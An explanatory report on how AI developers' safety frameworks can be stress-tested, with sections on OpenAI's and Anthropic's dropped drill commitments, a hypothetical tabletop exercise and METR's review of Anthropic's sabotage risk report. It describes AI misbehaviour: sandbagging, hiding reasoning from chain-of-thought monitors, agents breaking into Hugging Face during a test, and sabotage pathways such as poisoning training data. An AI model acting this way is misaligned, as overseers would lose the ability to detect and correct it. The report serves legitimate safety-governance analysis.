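# Stress-testing AI safety frameworks with tabletop exercises and adversarial review

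## What it means to test a safety framework instead of a model

A safety framework is a written policy in which an AI developer explains how it will keep severe risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve roughly the same purpose. All three address catastrophic risks, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Stress-testing a framework means looking for conditions under which it would fail even if everyone followed it, or under which people would stop following it.

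*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers with a published framework as of September 2026. They are the laboratories behind the best-known chatbots (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the cloud and chip companies Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, and four smaller or regional developers (Cohere, Magic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also counted twelve in March 2025, so the number is the same as it was a year and a half earlier. Twenty companies have pledged to write a framework, sixteen of them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading companies, found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged the French developer Mistral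 to publish a full one.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. It applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Each company designs its own risk practices, and the state verifies them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, but one that follows a badly designed framework may satisfy the law without reducing the danger.

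### The parts of a framework

A framework begins with threat models, which are accounts of how a model could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. The most common in METR's survey are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The developer uses a threat model to set a capability threshold, which is a description of the level of ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, if it can give meaningful help that enables a person with only basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. Staff run evaluations to test whether a model has reached a threshold. Safeguards limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of the model. They include filters on requests and answers, monitoring of users, and security around the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes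 up a trained model). The last part is the decision procedure, which sets out who receives the evidence, who advises, who decides, how fast, and who can overrule the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, and the company's leadership can override the group.

An if-then rule ties these parts together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pair of indicators, one for risk and one for safeguards. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching level, and if it cannot, the developer should pause. The pairing needs an argument that the safeguards are sufficient for that level of capability. Not every framework is complete, even on paper. All twelve that METR examined in December 2025 contained safeguards for deployment, but only nine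 contained capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

### Passing the test and asking the right question

Until June 2026 xAI's framework accepted a model for deployment if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. Suppose a model scores 45 percent. It passes, and the evaluation may be beyond reproach, carefully run and honestly reported. But no run of the benchmark can settle whether nearly one lie in two is a sensible limit, whether honesty on this benchmark has much to do with the dangers at issue, or who would have stopped the launch at 55 percent. Those are questions about the framework. (xAI has since replaced the number with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk. The odd limit has gone, and so has the part of the rule that an outsider could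 check.)

A model evaluation measures what a model can do, while red-teaming a model is more hostile. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines red-teaming as dedicated people actively seeking vulnerabilities, limitations and opportunities for misuse. Red-teamers can also attack the safeguards around a model. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review of Anthropic's written argument about the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewing such an argument comes much closer to testing the framework, because a flaw in the argument may also be a flaw in the policy under which Anthropic's staff made it.

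Grading a framework is different from testing it. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. They state that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A low score is therefore good evidence that the text has gaps, but even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the framework works.

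### Five places where a framework can fail

The simplest way a safety framework can fail is by leaving out a threat. METR's survey lists harmful manipulation and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) among the threats in Google DeepMind's framework, but only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks in Meta's framework at the time. Meta's staff could have run every evaluation in that document correctly and learned nothing about loss of control. The Future of Life Institute had found provisions for that risk at Meta by the summer of 2026. Adding a threat is easier once others have named it, and Stelling and colleagues found that most developers score near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified.

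Developers may also identify the right threat but mismeasure the capability. Evaluators may get less out of a model than a determined user would because they give it worse tools or less time, or because the model conceals what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities. Vague thresholds make the problem worse. Google DeepMind once described a threshold for automated research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but Zhu records that the later text refers only to "historical rates". Two competent evaluators with the same data could now disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold without either misreading the policy.

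A safeguard can be weaker than the developer assumed, and it can weaken over time as attackers find new methods, even if the model stays the same. How much this matters depends on which decisions the framework bases on the safeguard. In April 2026 Meta changed its response to a "high" risk finding from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new text still rules out external deployment of such a model unless Meta has strong evidence that the mitigations withstand attack. If Meta's staff overestimate the mitigations, they could release a dangerous model while following the rule.

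The decision procedure may also be too slow or too unclear to use. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for actions as serious as a pause, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives, and found no xAI procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision. Speed is harder to judge than clarity, because a reader of the document cannot see how long a decision would take.

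Finally, people may not follow the framework when doing so hurts the business. Other dangerous industries guard against this with risk officers and internal auditors who are independent of the product side. Among the twelve developers, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven scored zero on internal audit. A company under pressure can also rewrite a rule before it applies instead of openly breaking it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors' actions. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments and found that 230 weakened, removed or relocated them. Some of these may be reasonable corrections of early drafts. But a test applies to the version in force at the time, and Anthropic alone issued five versions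 of its policy between February and July 2026.

### The methods and their reach

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) treat stress testing as a sign of a robust framework. They suggest pre-mortems, lists of worst cases and having independent outsiders red-team the framework. They mention drills separately, as a way to monitor whether staff comply. Tabletop exercises serve partly to test the framework and partly to check compliance.

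A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people in assigned roles, such as chief executive, head of safety and head of product, decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. The organisers introduce new facts, called injects, to force a choice. Because the players must act on the rules as written, they quickly find unclear ones, for example when two players discover that each thought the other held the veto. Organisers can also add pressure, such as a rival's launch, but no player stands to lose a real bonus, so good behaviour in the exercise is little evidence of how people would behave at work. Players learn almost nothing about mismeasured capabilities or weak safeguards, because the organisers declare what the evaluation found and whether the safeguard held. A threat missing from the framework comes up only if an organiser or player thinks of it.

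In a drill, staff carry out all or part of the procedure. Someone announces a mock evaluation result, and the people on duty must actually block the release. Unlike a discussion, a drill measures the time from alarm to action. It also exposes missing permissions, absent deputies and steps that staff habitually skip. If staff switch on the safeguard during the drill, they learn whether it starts, but not whether it would stop a skilled attacker. Drills are poor at finding threats the framework has missed, since staff can rehearse only a procedure that exists.

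In a pre-mortem, participants assume that the framework has already failed, and each writes down why. The method requires few resources and can cover all five kinds of failure. It may be most useful for revealing what employees know but do not bring up in meetings, for instance that the product team wins every argument about dates. It produces only hypotheses, which someone then has to check by other means.

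Reviewers can also list worst cases and check whether the framework would give adequate protection in each. Alaga and colleagues note that the nuclear industry has called this approach deterministic risk assessment. Analysts assume an accident, such as the rupture of a large coolant pipe, and work out whether the plant's safety systems would cope, whereas in probabilistic assessment they estimate how often an accident will happen. The deterministic approach is useful for AI because it doesn't require accident frequencies, which nobody has for model-assisted bioweapons. It works well for finding weak safeguards, and also mismeasured capabilities if the list includes an evaluation that underestimates the model's capabilities. However, it misses threats that nobody listed, and reviewers working on paper tend to assume that staff will follow the procedure on time.

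In an adversarial review, a person or team tries to find where the framework, or an argument made under it, fails. They ask why a threshold isn't lower and what evidence connects a safeguard with an acceptable level of risk. Outsiders may notice a threat that the company's own staff have stopped seeing, and a careful reader can find decisions that the text assigns to nobody. Reviewers need access to more than the published text to check the evidence behind a measurement. Even with that access, reading can't show how fast people will act or whether they will follow the framework.

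### One invented clause, five methods

The following example is invented. A developer's framework says that "a model above threshold T is not deployed until safeguard S is in place". T is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in software without human help, and S is a filter that blocks requests for such attacks. Real clauses can be very similar. For example, OpenAI has committed not to deploy models that reach a High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized".

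The company starts with a tabletop exercise. It is Thursday, the launch is on Monday, and the evaluation has come back above T. The head of product reports that S is running. An inject follows: S works in English and has never been tried in other languages. Is it "in place"? The players argue, then notice that the clause names nobody who can settle the argument. *Who has the authority to declare that S is in place, and can the chief executive overrule that person?*

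For the drill, the head of safety sends out a mock result above T on an ordinary afternoon. The duty engineer reads it within minutes but lacks the permission to stop the release, and the colleague who has it is on a plane. The launch system would have gone ahead on schedule. *How many hours pass between a result above T and a release that is really blocked?*

In the pre-mortem, staff hear that a year has passed, that everybody obeyed the clause and that a serious attack happened anyway. One writes that employees had been using the model inside the company for two months before launch, with broad access to its systems, and that nobody counted this as deployment. Another writes that management moved T upwards the week before the result came in. *What does the word "deployed" leave out, and who can change T?*

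The worst-case list has three entries. If thieves steal the model's weights before launch, the clause gives no protection, because the thieves will not install S. If the evaluation reads below T when the true capability is above it, nothing triggers the clause. If attackers defeat S the day after launch, the company has already met its obligation, and the clause contains no duty to withdraw the model. *In which of these cases does the clause require anybody to do anything?*

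The adversarial reviewer asks for the evidence that S works and learns that the company tested it on the previous model, which was barely above T. The new one is far above it. The clause treats every model over the line alike, so the same filter suffices on paper for a model twice as capable. *What is the argument that S is enough for this model, and at what level of capability would it stop being enough?*

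A repaired clause might require S before any internal or external use of a model that could plausibly be above T. It would name an officer outside the product side who must confirm that S has withstood attack on that specific model, and it would set a deadline for withdrawing the model if S later fails. The new clause would also be three times as long, with more steps for a tired engineer to get wrong, so the company would have to run the drill again.

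## Emergency drills promised by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in their main safety frameworks to rehearse emergencies, and both have since removed the promise. OpenAI dropped its commitment to yearly drills in April 2025, with a one-line explanation. Anthropic's clause was in force in May 2025 but is missing from the July 2026 version. The frameworks don't show whether either company ever held a drill.

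### OpenAI's yearly drills

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, listed safety drills among its accountability measures, along with outside audits and access for external researchers. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of staff from across the company, would call for the drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis". The Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, would manage them.

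OpenAI (2023) wanted the organisation to build "muscle memory" by practising its default responses to foreseeable emergencies. It also wanted to work out "how to stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". This is unusual in a company policy because it in effect admits that staff might know the right response and still not carry it out, whether because a launch is near or nobody likes to be the one who stops things.

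OpenAI's promise was weaker than it appears, because a yearly drill was only a recommended minimum and the company didn't define what counted as one. An hour's discussion might have been enough. Drills also had to go through the company's standard decision process, in which the advisory group's chair makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the board can overrule. The chief executive could therefore have turned down a drill meant to test their own response.

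The same chain handles evidence about dangerous models, and a drill would have tested it. The Preparedness team runs the evaluations and keeps a scorecard that rates risk from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The team reports every month to the advisory group, the board and the leadership, which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The advisory group assesses each case it receives, and its chair forwards the case to leadership with a draft of possible next steps. The board receives the documents without having to ask and can reverse leadership's decision.

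OpenAI devoted two sentences to a fast track for emergencies. If a severe risk develops rapidly, the Preparedness team can ask the advisory group to process its report urgently, and the chair should coordinate with leadership on any immediate response. OpenAI set no deadline and named no deputy for the chair.

The advisory group has little power. Leadership appoints its members and chair, in consultation with the board, and can make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI specified that the group cannot "filibuster". That makes sense in an emergency, when waiting for a committee could be the worst option, but it also lets a chief executive in a hurry skip the only people whose job is to assess the evidence. Readers can't tell from the policy whether leadership would skip the group out of necessity or haste, and a drill would give at least some indication.

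### "Deprioritize safety drills"

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. The tenth entry in its change log begins, "Deprioritize safety drills, as we are shifting our attention to a more durable approach". That approach is to keep red-teaming the safeguards and assessing how well they work. The word "drills" appears nowhere else in the document.

This reason has some merit. A yearly drill shows how a company responds on one day, while models and safeguards change all the time, and a red-teamer who gets past a filter has found a real weakness in it. OpenAI's examples of how to assess safeguards also included some real response times, such as how long staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its restrictions). Figures from daily work may well be better evidence than those from a rehearsal.

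However, all of this tests only the safeguards and the staff who operate them. Red-teaming doesn't show how long the advisory group and the chief executive take to reach a decision, or whether they reach one when it would be expensive. Drills were supposed to test that. Version 2 drops them without a replacement, even though its introduction says OpenAI's coming models would need "a new level of planning and coordination across the company".

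Version 2 kept the emergency procedure but made it vaguer. In 2023 the Preparedness team could request the fast track. Now "we can request" it, and a staff member who sees an emergency can't tell from the text whether "we" includes them. Version 2 also drops the monthly report to the board and the board's say in who sits on the advisory group. The board can still reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee keeps "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports.

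OpenAI has since published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. It contains no promise of drills either, but it describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A possible incident may come to light through automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it qualifies, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the damage and look for the root cause, and the company checks whether it must report the incident to the authorities. Afterwards OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed".

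This procedure is more detailed than the two sentences on the fast track, and it's probably more useful for a leak or a wave of misuse. OpenAI may well rehearse it internally, but it hasn't promised to, and even the review after a real incident is optional.

OpenAI also promises a Framework Assessment at least once every twelve months. The assessors consider whether the document is still adequate given new laws, more capable models, better safeguards, incidents in the industry and new best practices. If they find that the company has departed from the European code, OpenAI will draft a plan to correct this. An assessor could do all of this at a desk and conclude that the procedure is adequate without anyone having tried to use it.

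In August 2026 OpenAI had a strong reason to reconsider, because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test and its next model, Astra, looked as if it might be more dangerous than any before it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described an urgent need to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment, which are all technical safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, and no rewritten version seems to have come out by mid-November.

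On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an account of its new practices. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its release. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the systems that contain them. OpenAI thus still prefers continuous red-teaming, as it did in April 2025, but now does it on a much larger scale.

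Two of the new measures come close to a drill. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring on, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had originally broken in. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room", from which staff can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Both figures are impressive if accurate, but neither includes the time someone needs to decide, after an alert, whether to give the stop instruction.

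It's also unclear who would run a drill at OpenAI today. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. To bring the drills back, the rewritten framework would have to specify who runs them.

### Anthropic's readiness exercises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025. Under "Readiness" in section 7.1, Anthropic committed to developing internal procedures for three kinds of incident. The first is a model reaching a capability threshold that requires the company to pause training. The second is a security incident involving a model's weights, such as theft. The third is the discovery of a severe jailbreak or other serious vulnerability in a released model, which may require the company to restrict access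 to it. The clause ends with a promise to hold drills: "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios."

Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI about what it would rehearse but gave fewer details otherwise. It put nobody in charge of the exercises and didn't promise to report on them. It also didn't say how often it would hold them, so a single session in 2025 would have kept the promise.

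Anthropic's policy set out what would happen if a model needed the stronger protections called ASL-3 and the company couldn't put them in place at once. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. They had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy. If no interim measure was good enough, the company would withdraw the model from the market or even delete its weights. The organisers of an exercise could have taken players through these steps one at a time and watched where they began to hesitate.

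An appendix to version 2.2 also lists "compliance drills" among routine security operations. The item concerns ordinary information security and is little evidence that senior managers would take part.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Its governance section lists eight commitments, including regular briefings for the Trust, a channel for anonymous reports of noncompliance and a yearly third-party review of whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. None of the eight covers readiness or exercises, and Anthropic's change log doesn't record the deletion of the earlier clause on them. The clause most likely disappeared in version 3.0, of February 2026, which Anthropic describes as a comprehensive rewrite, since the notes on the four later versions don't mention it either.

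Dropping the promise of exercises suggests that Anthropic no longer regards them as a central measure, since it writes that it wants to keep the policy to its most central measures. It doesn't prove that Anthropic has stopped preparing for emergencies. Anthropic says it deals with legal requirements, including those of SB 53, in separate compliance documents, and its incident procedures could well have moved there. But the yearly reviewer could have asked to see the records of an exercise while the promise stood, and version 3.4 contains no such promise to check.

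There may be less left to rehearse for the pause in training. In version 2.2, Anthropic tied pauses to its own models and protections. In version 3.4, it commits to delaying development only in certain situations that also depend on its competitors. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. An exercise on pausing would now have to start with an argument about how far competitors have got, which would probably make it harder than before but still worthwhile. The rewrite doesn't make it any less useful to rehearse for stolen weights and severe jailbreaks, since those emergencies are the same as they were in 2025.

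### Not done or not disclosed

OpenAI's drill clause was in force for almost sixteen months. Under the recommended schedule, the company should have held at least one drill by December 2024. The change log doesn't show whether it did, because a company could "deprioritize" drills after learning little from several or without ever having held one.

Neither company had promised to publish anything about its drills. In 2023, OpenAI planned to document its reports and decisions and make them visible to its board and, with some redactions, its staff. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would publish summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards, and periodically some information about suspected noncompliance. That information might have revealed a skipped drill, but only if an employee had noticed and reported it. The lack of a public record therefore doesn't show that no drill took place.

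A company's silence about a drill is weak evidence that the drill either didn't happen or went badly. If its chief executive had stopped a training run within an hour during a mock emergency, the company would have good reason to publicize it, whereas it would have reason to keep quiet about a drill that went badly. But companies leave plenty of harmless things unpublished, so nobody should conclude from silence alone that a developer failed. Nor should anyone credit a developer with a drill just because its policy once promised one.

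The frameworks give no reason for keeping drills confidential, but both companies explain why they withhold parts of other safety documents. Anthropic lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and individual privacy. OpenAI says it may redact or summarise its published results where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety.

Some of these reasons apply well to drills. The record of an exercise on stolen weights may show which server nobody was watching, which would be valuable to a thief, and may name the junior engineer who missed the alarm. It makes sense to keep such details private, especially until someone has fixed the weaknesses. But this doesn't justify hiding that the exercise took place, when it happened, whether the chief executive took part or how many of the resulting repairs are outstanding. Anthropic already does something similar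 in its risk reports, which are its published assessments of the danger from its models. It discloses that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, and an equivalent disclosure for an exercise would fit on half a page.

### A tabletop exercise on the 2023 procedure

The following exercise is hypothetical. It has six players: the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, another member of the group, the chief executive, the head of product and a member of the board. They may use only OpenAI's December 2023 framework. In the scenario, a large model is nine days from the end of its training.

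By 6 p.m. on Friday, the Preparedness team has tested an unfinished version of the model. The team gave it ten well-defended practice networks and a one-line goal, and it broke into three of them with what look like new methods. During one of the attacks, an engineer restarted a crashed tool. Under the framework, a model is "critical" for cybersecurity if it "can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a high-level goal alone. Is this model critical?

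The rules also apply during training, so the result counts even though the model is unfinished. A forecast that the model will reach the critical level is enough to trigger the company's duties. The company must then have measures in place that bring the remaining risk down to "high" or lower, and it may keep making the model more capable only if it can reasonably assure itself that this is safe. Work that makes the model safer may continue.

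But the text contains no success rate, so the players can't say whether three out of ten is enough. The head of Preparedness thinks it is, while the head of product points to the restarted tool. They also don't know who sets the risk level. The Preparedness team maintains the scorecard, but approving a change to it is a step the chair may propose to leadership. It is therefore unclear whether the model becomes critical when the team writes that down or only when the chief executive agrees. Meanwhile, the training run continues because nobody has a clear duty to stop it while the others argue.

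OpenAI has since narrowed this gap. Version 2 requires it to halt development of a critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI adds in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. In August 2026, it wrote of Astra that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". OpenAI paused some of its work, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Players who have only the 2023 text lack this precedent.

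At 8 p.m. on Friday, the head of Preparedness requests the fast track. The chair of the advisory group is on an eleven-hour flight without an internet connection, so the organisers send the person playing the chair out of the room.

Leadership can still act without the group, and the chief executive could stop the run at once. But the chair makes the group's final decisions and forwards its cases, and has no deputy. The remaining member doesn't know whether the group can recommend anything that night. The head of Preparedness isn't sure whether the fast track allows a direct call to the chief executive, but decides that it hardly matters and makes the call.

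The chief executive is at a wedding and asks the head of product to stand in until the morning. The players look this up and find that leadership means the chief executive "or a person designated by them", with no restriction on who that may be. Nobody has broken a rule so far, but the head of product, who is responsible for the launch date, now decides, without any recommendation from the advisory group, whether to stop the run.

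**At 9 a.m. on Saturday,** a rival launches a model that appears to be just as good at hacking and has weaker safeguards. The head of product argues that a pause no longer protects anyone, because attackers will use the rival's model.

The board member points out that this argument has no basis in the 2023 safety rules, which make no exception for what competitors do. But the company can change the rules. Any team may propose an amendment, with the evidence for and against it, which goes through the usual chain to leadership for a decision. There is no waiting period, so the head of product, still standing in, could approve an exception on Saturday and apply it to this model on Sunday. The board could reverse that if it heard in time. It has a right to the documents, but the rules set no deadline for sending them. The board member asks whether training continues while the board deliberates,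 and nobody can find an answer.

Saturday would go differently under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The head of product would now have a legitimate argument, but would have to show what safeguards the rival uses. The players could easily spend much of the exercise debating what counts as rigorous confirmation.

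After the exercise, the organisers write an after-action report, which records what the exercise tested, what went wrong and who must fix it by when. It might contain these entries:

| What went wrong | Repair | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training continued while the players argued about the risk level | Training stops whenever the Preparedness team can't rule out the critical level, until leadership decides | Head of Preparedness | Two weeks |
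| The chair was out of reach | Two named deputies, and an answer to every fast-track request within four hours | Chair of the advisory group | One week |
| The head of product stood in for the chief executive | Nobody responsible for a launch may take safety decisions about that model | Chief executive | One month |
| Leadership could have changed the rule over the weekend | Amendments don't apply to a model already under review | Board | Next meeting |

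The first repair would be the most expensive. A false alarm on a Friday evening could leave thousands of chips idle until Monday, and after two or three of these the evaluators would feel some pressure to round their results down. OpenAI may have closed some of these gaps in documents it hasn't published. An on-call list would quickly solve the problem of the missing chair, and the incident response plan may well name people who can stop a run. OpenAI's staff would have to play the exercise with those documents to find out.

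## Independent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has disclosed far more about the reviews of its risk reports than about its drills. In these reports, it states how much risk its models pose and argues for that assessment. Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR read unpublished versions, ask questions and publish its criticism. In the first review, which is also the best documented, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with all of its reasoning. One of METR's questions exposed a mistake in what Anthropic had said about its training process.

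### How a review of an argument tests the framework

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The case had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. If the case was unsound and nobody noticed, Anthropic could have followed every rule in the policy and still run a dangerous model.

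A developer might argue that its model can't do serious harm because it fails at tasks that take longer than an hour. A reviewer can dispute the premise (perhaps the model succeeds with better tools), the evidence (perhaps the developer tested only programming) or the inference (perhaps ten minutes is long enough to do serious harm). Any of these flaws would matter beyond the one report because the next report will probably rely on the same threshold and kinds of test.

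### The pilot report of 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for future obligations under the policy. The report deals mainly with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had judged to be below the threshold, so no decision formally depended on the outcome. It assesses "sabotage risk", the risk that a model takes misaligned actions on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and excludes deliberate misuse by humans. The report team concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

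Bowman (2025) explains in a talk about the project, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that the team had planned a neater argument. It would have shown separately that the model was too weak to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of doing so, and that staff would stop it if it tried. None of these arguments was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The team couldn't rule out that a model would, on rare occasions, drop its normal character. And no leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to catch it reliably.

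The team therefore listed nine pathways to catastrophe and argued for each that the risk was low. They included tampering with safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions inside a major government. Three general claims about Opus 4 supported the case on most of them:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
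- On complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

The analysis took about six months and ran to some 60 pages. In the later months, the team mostly asked people who would notice if the model did something odd, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. Players in a tabletop exercise face much the same questions, but Anthropic's staff answered them in conversation and never had to act on the answers. Even so, before any reviewer had given a verdict, the team learned that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered in two or three of the pathways.

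### What the two reviewers could see

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. The team's leader says in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that an earlier update of the policy had mandated internal review. According to Bowman, the team had all the information the report's authors had. It checked the facts, ran its own analysis of many results and wrote what was in effect a critique.

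METR started its official review on 20 August 2025 and based its verdict on the report's 26 October version. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small group of its staff received the report with and without the planned redactions and could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. They also saw the evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below the threshold, samples of data from its alignment tests, and a draft of the internal review.

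METR also sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions its assessment would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a relevant ability, and another was that METR knew of every special tool or technique that made the model more capable. Anthropic responded to all ten, but its answers remain confidential. METR asked that employees be able to read them, and got permission to interview staff who hadn't seen them. It managed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistency.

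One item on the list concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for revealing bad intentions there, it may learn to leave them out, which would make the reasoning less useful as a warning. Anthropic first said there had been negligible training pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It blamed internal miscommunication, which it said it discovered only because of METR's questions.

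This correction is the best evidence that the review was a real test, because the report's second and third claims both depended on the fact it corrected. It also affected Anthropic's practice. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had moved away from this kind of pressure in the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Bowman and colleagues say that their work with the reviewers supported changes in training.

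But METR found the error because Anthropic investigated and told the truth. A company that wanted to deceive its reviewer could have repeated its first answer. METR has acknowledged that it had to take many claims on good faith and that its practices wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the review. For example, it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, which supported the claim that the new model was not dramatically more capable.

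### Points accepted and points left standing

METR sorted its objections into minor, significant and critical ones. A significant objection casts real doubt on a claim, but only a critical one is likely to affect the report's main conclusion. An earlier version of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections, and the final version contains 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical ones. These totals don't show exactly how many points Anthropic accepted, because some of the final objections were new and Anthropic had dealt with other objections in conversation.

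| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | METR's verdict | An objection that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable at highly complex tasks | Agree | With very expensive tools it might manage hour-long software tasks |
| Can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agree | It might not need to write down its reasoning about misaligned goals |
| Unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Mostly agree | It might recognise alignment tests more easily than Anthropic assumed |

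The table includes two of the three significant objections, against the second and third claims. The other was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of the actions some pathways require, mainly targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data. METR pointed out that the difficulty depends on the precautions a company takes. Without any precautions, current systems might conceivably be capable of such sabotage.

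Anthropic accepted METR's advice to summarise the redacted material on how Opus 4 compared with other models, and the published report now includes some of this information. METR found the remaining redactions reasonable and said that the details of those comparisons were the only redacted material that affected its assessment.

Anthropic kept its wording on other points. In the published report, it still treats the model's weakness against simple jailbreaks as a sign of limited abilities, which METR thought barely counted as evidence. It also argues that a model would have few strategic reasons to pretend to be incapable. METR disagreed, because a misaligned model might want to hide its abilities until it had a better opportunity. Bowman and colleagues write that they don't endorse every concern in the two reviews and that more time might have resolved some disagreements. They decided to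 publish without waiting for consensus.

### The same conclusion for different reasons

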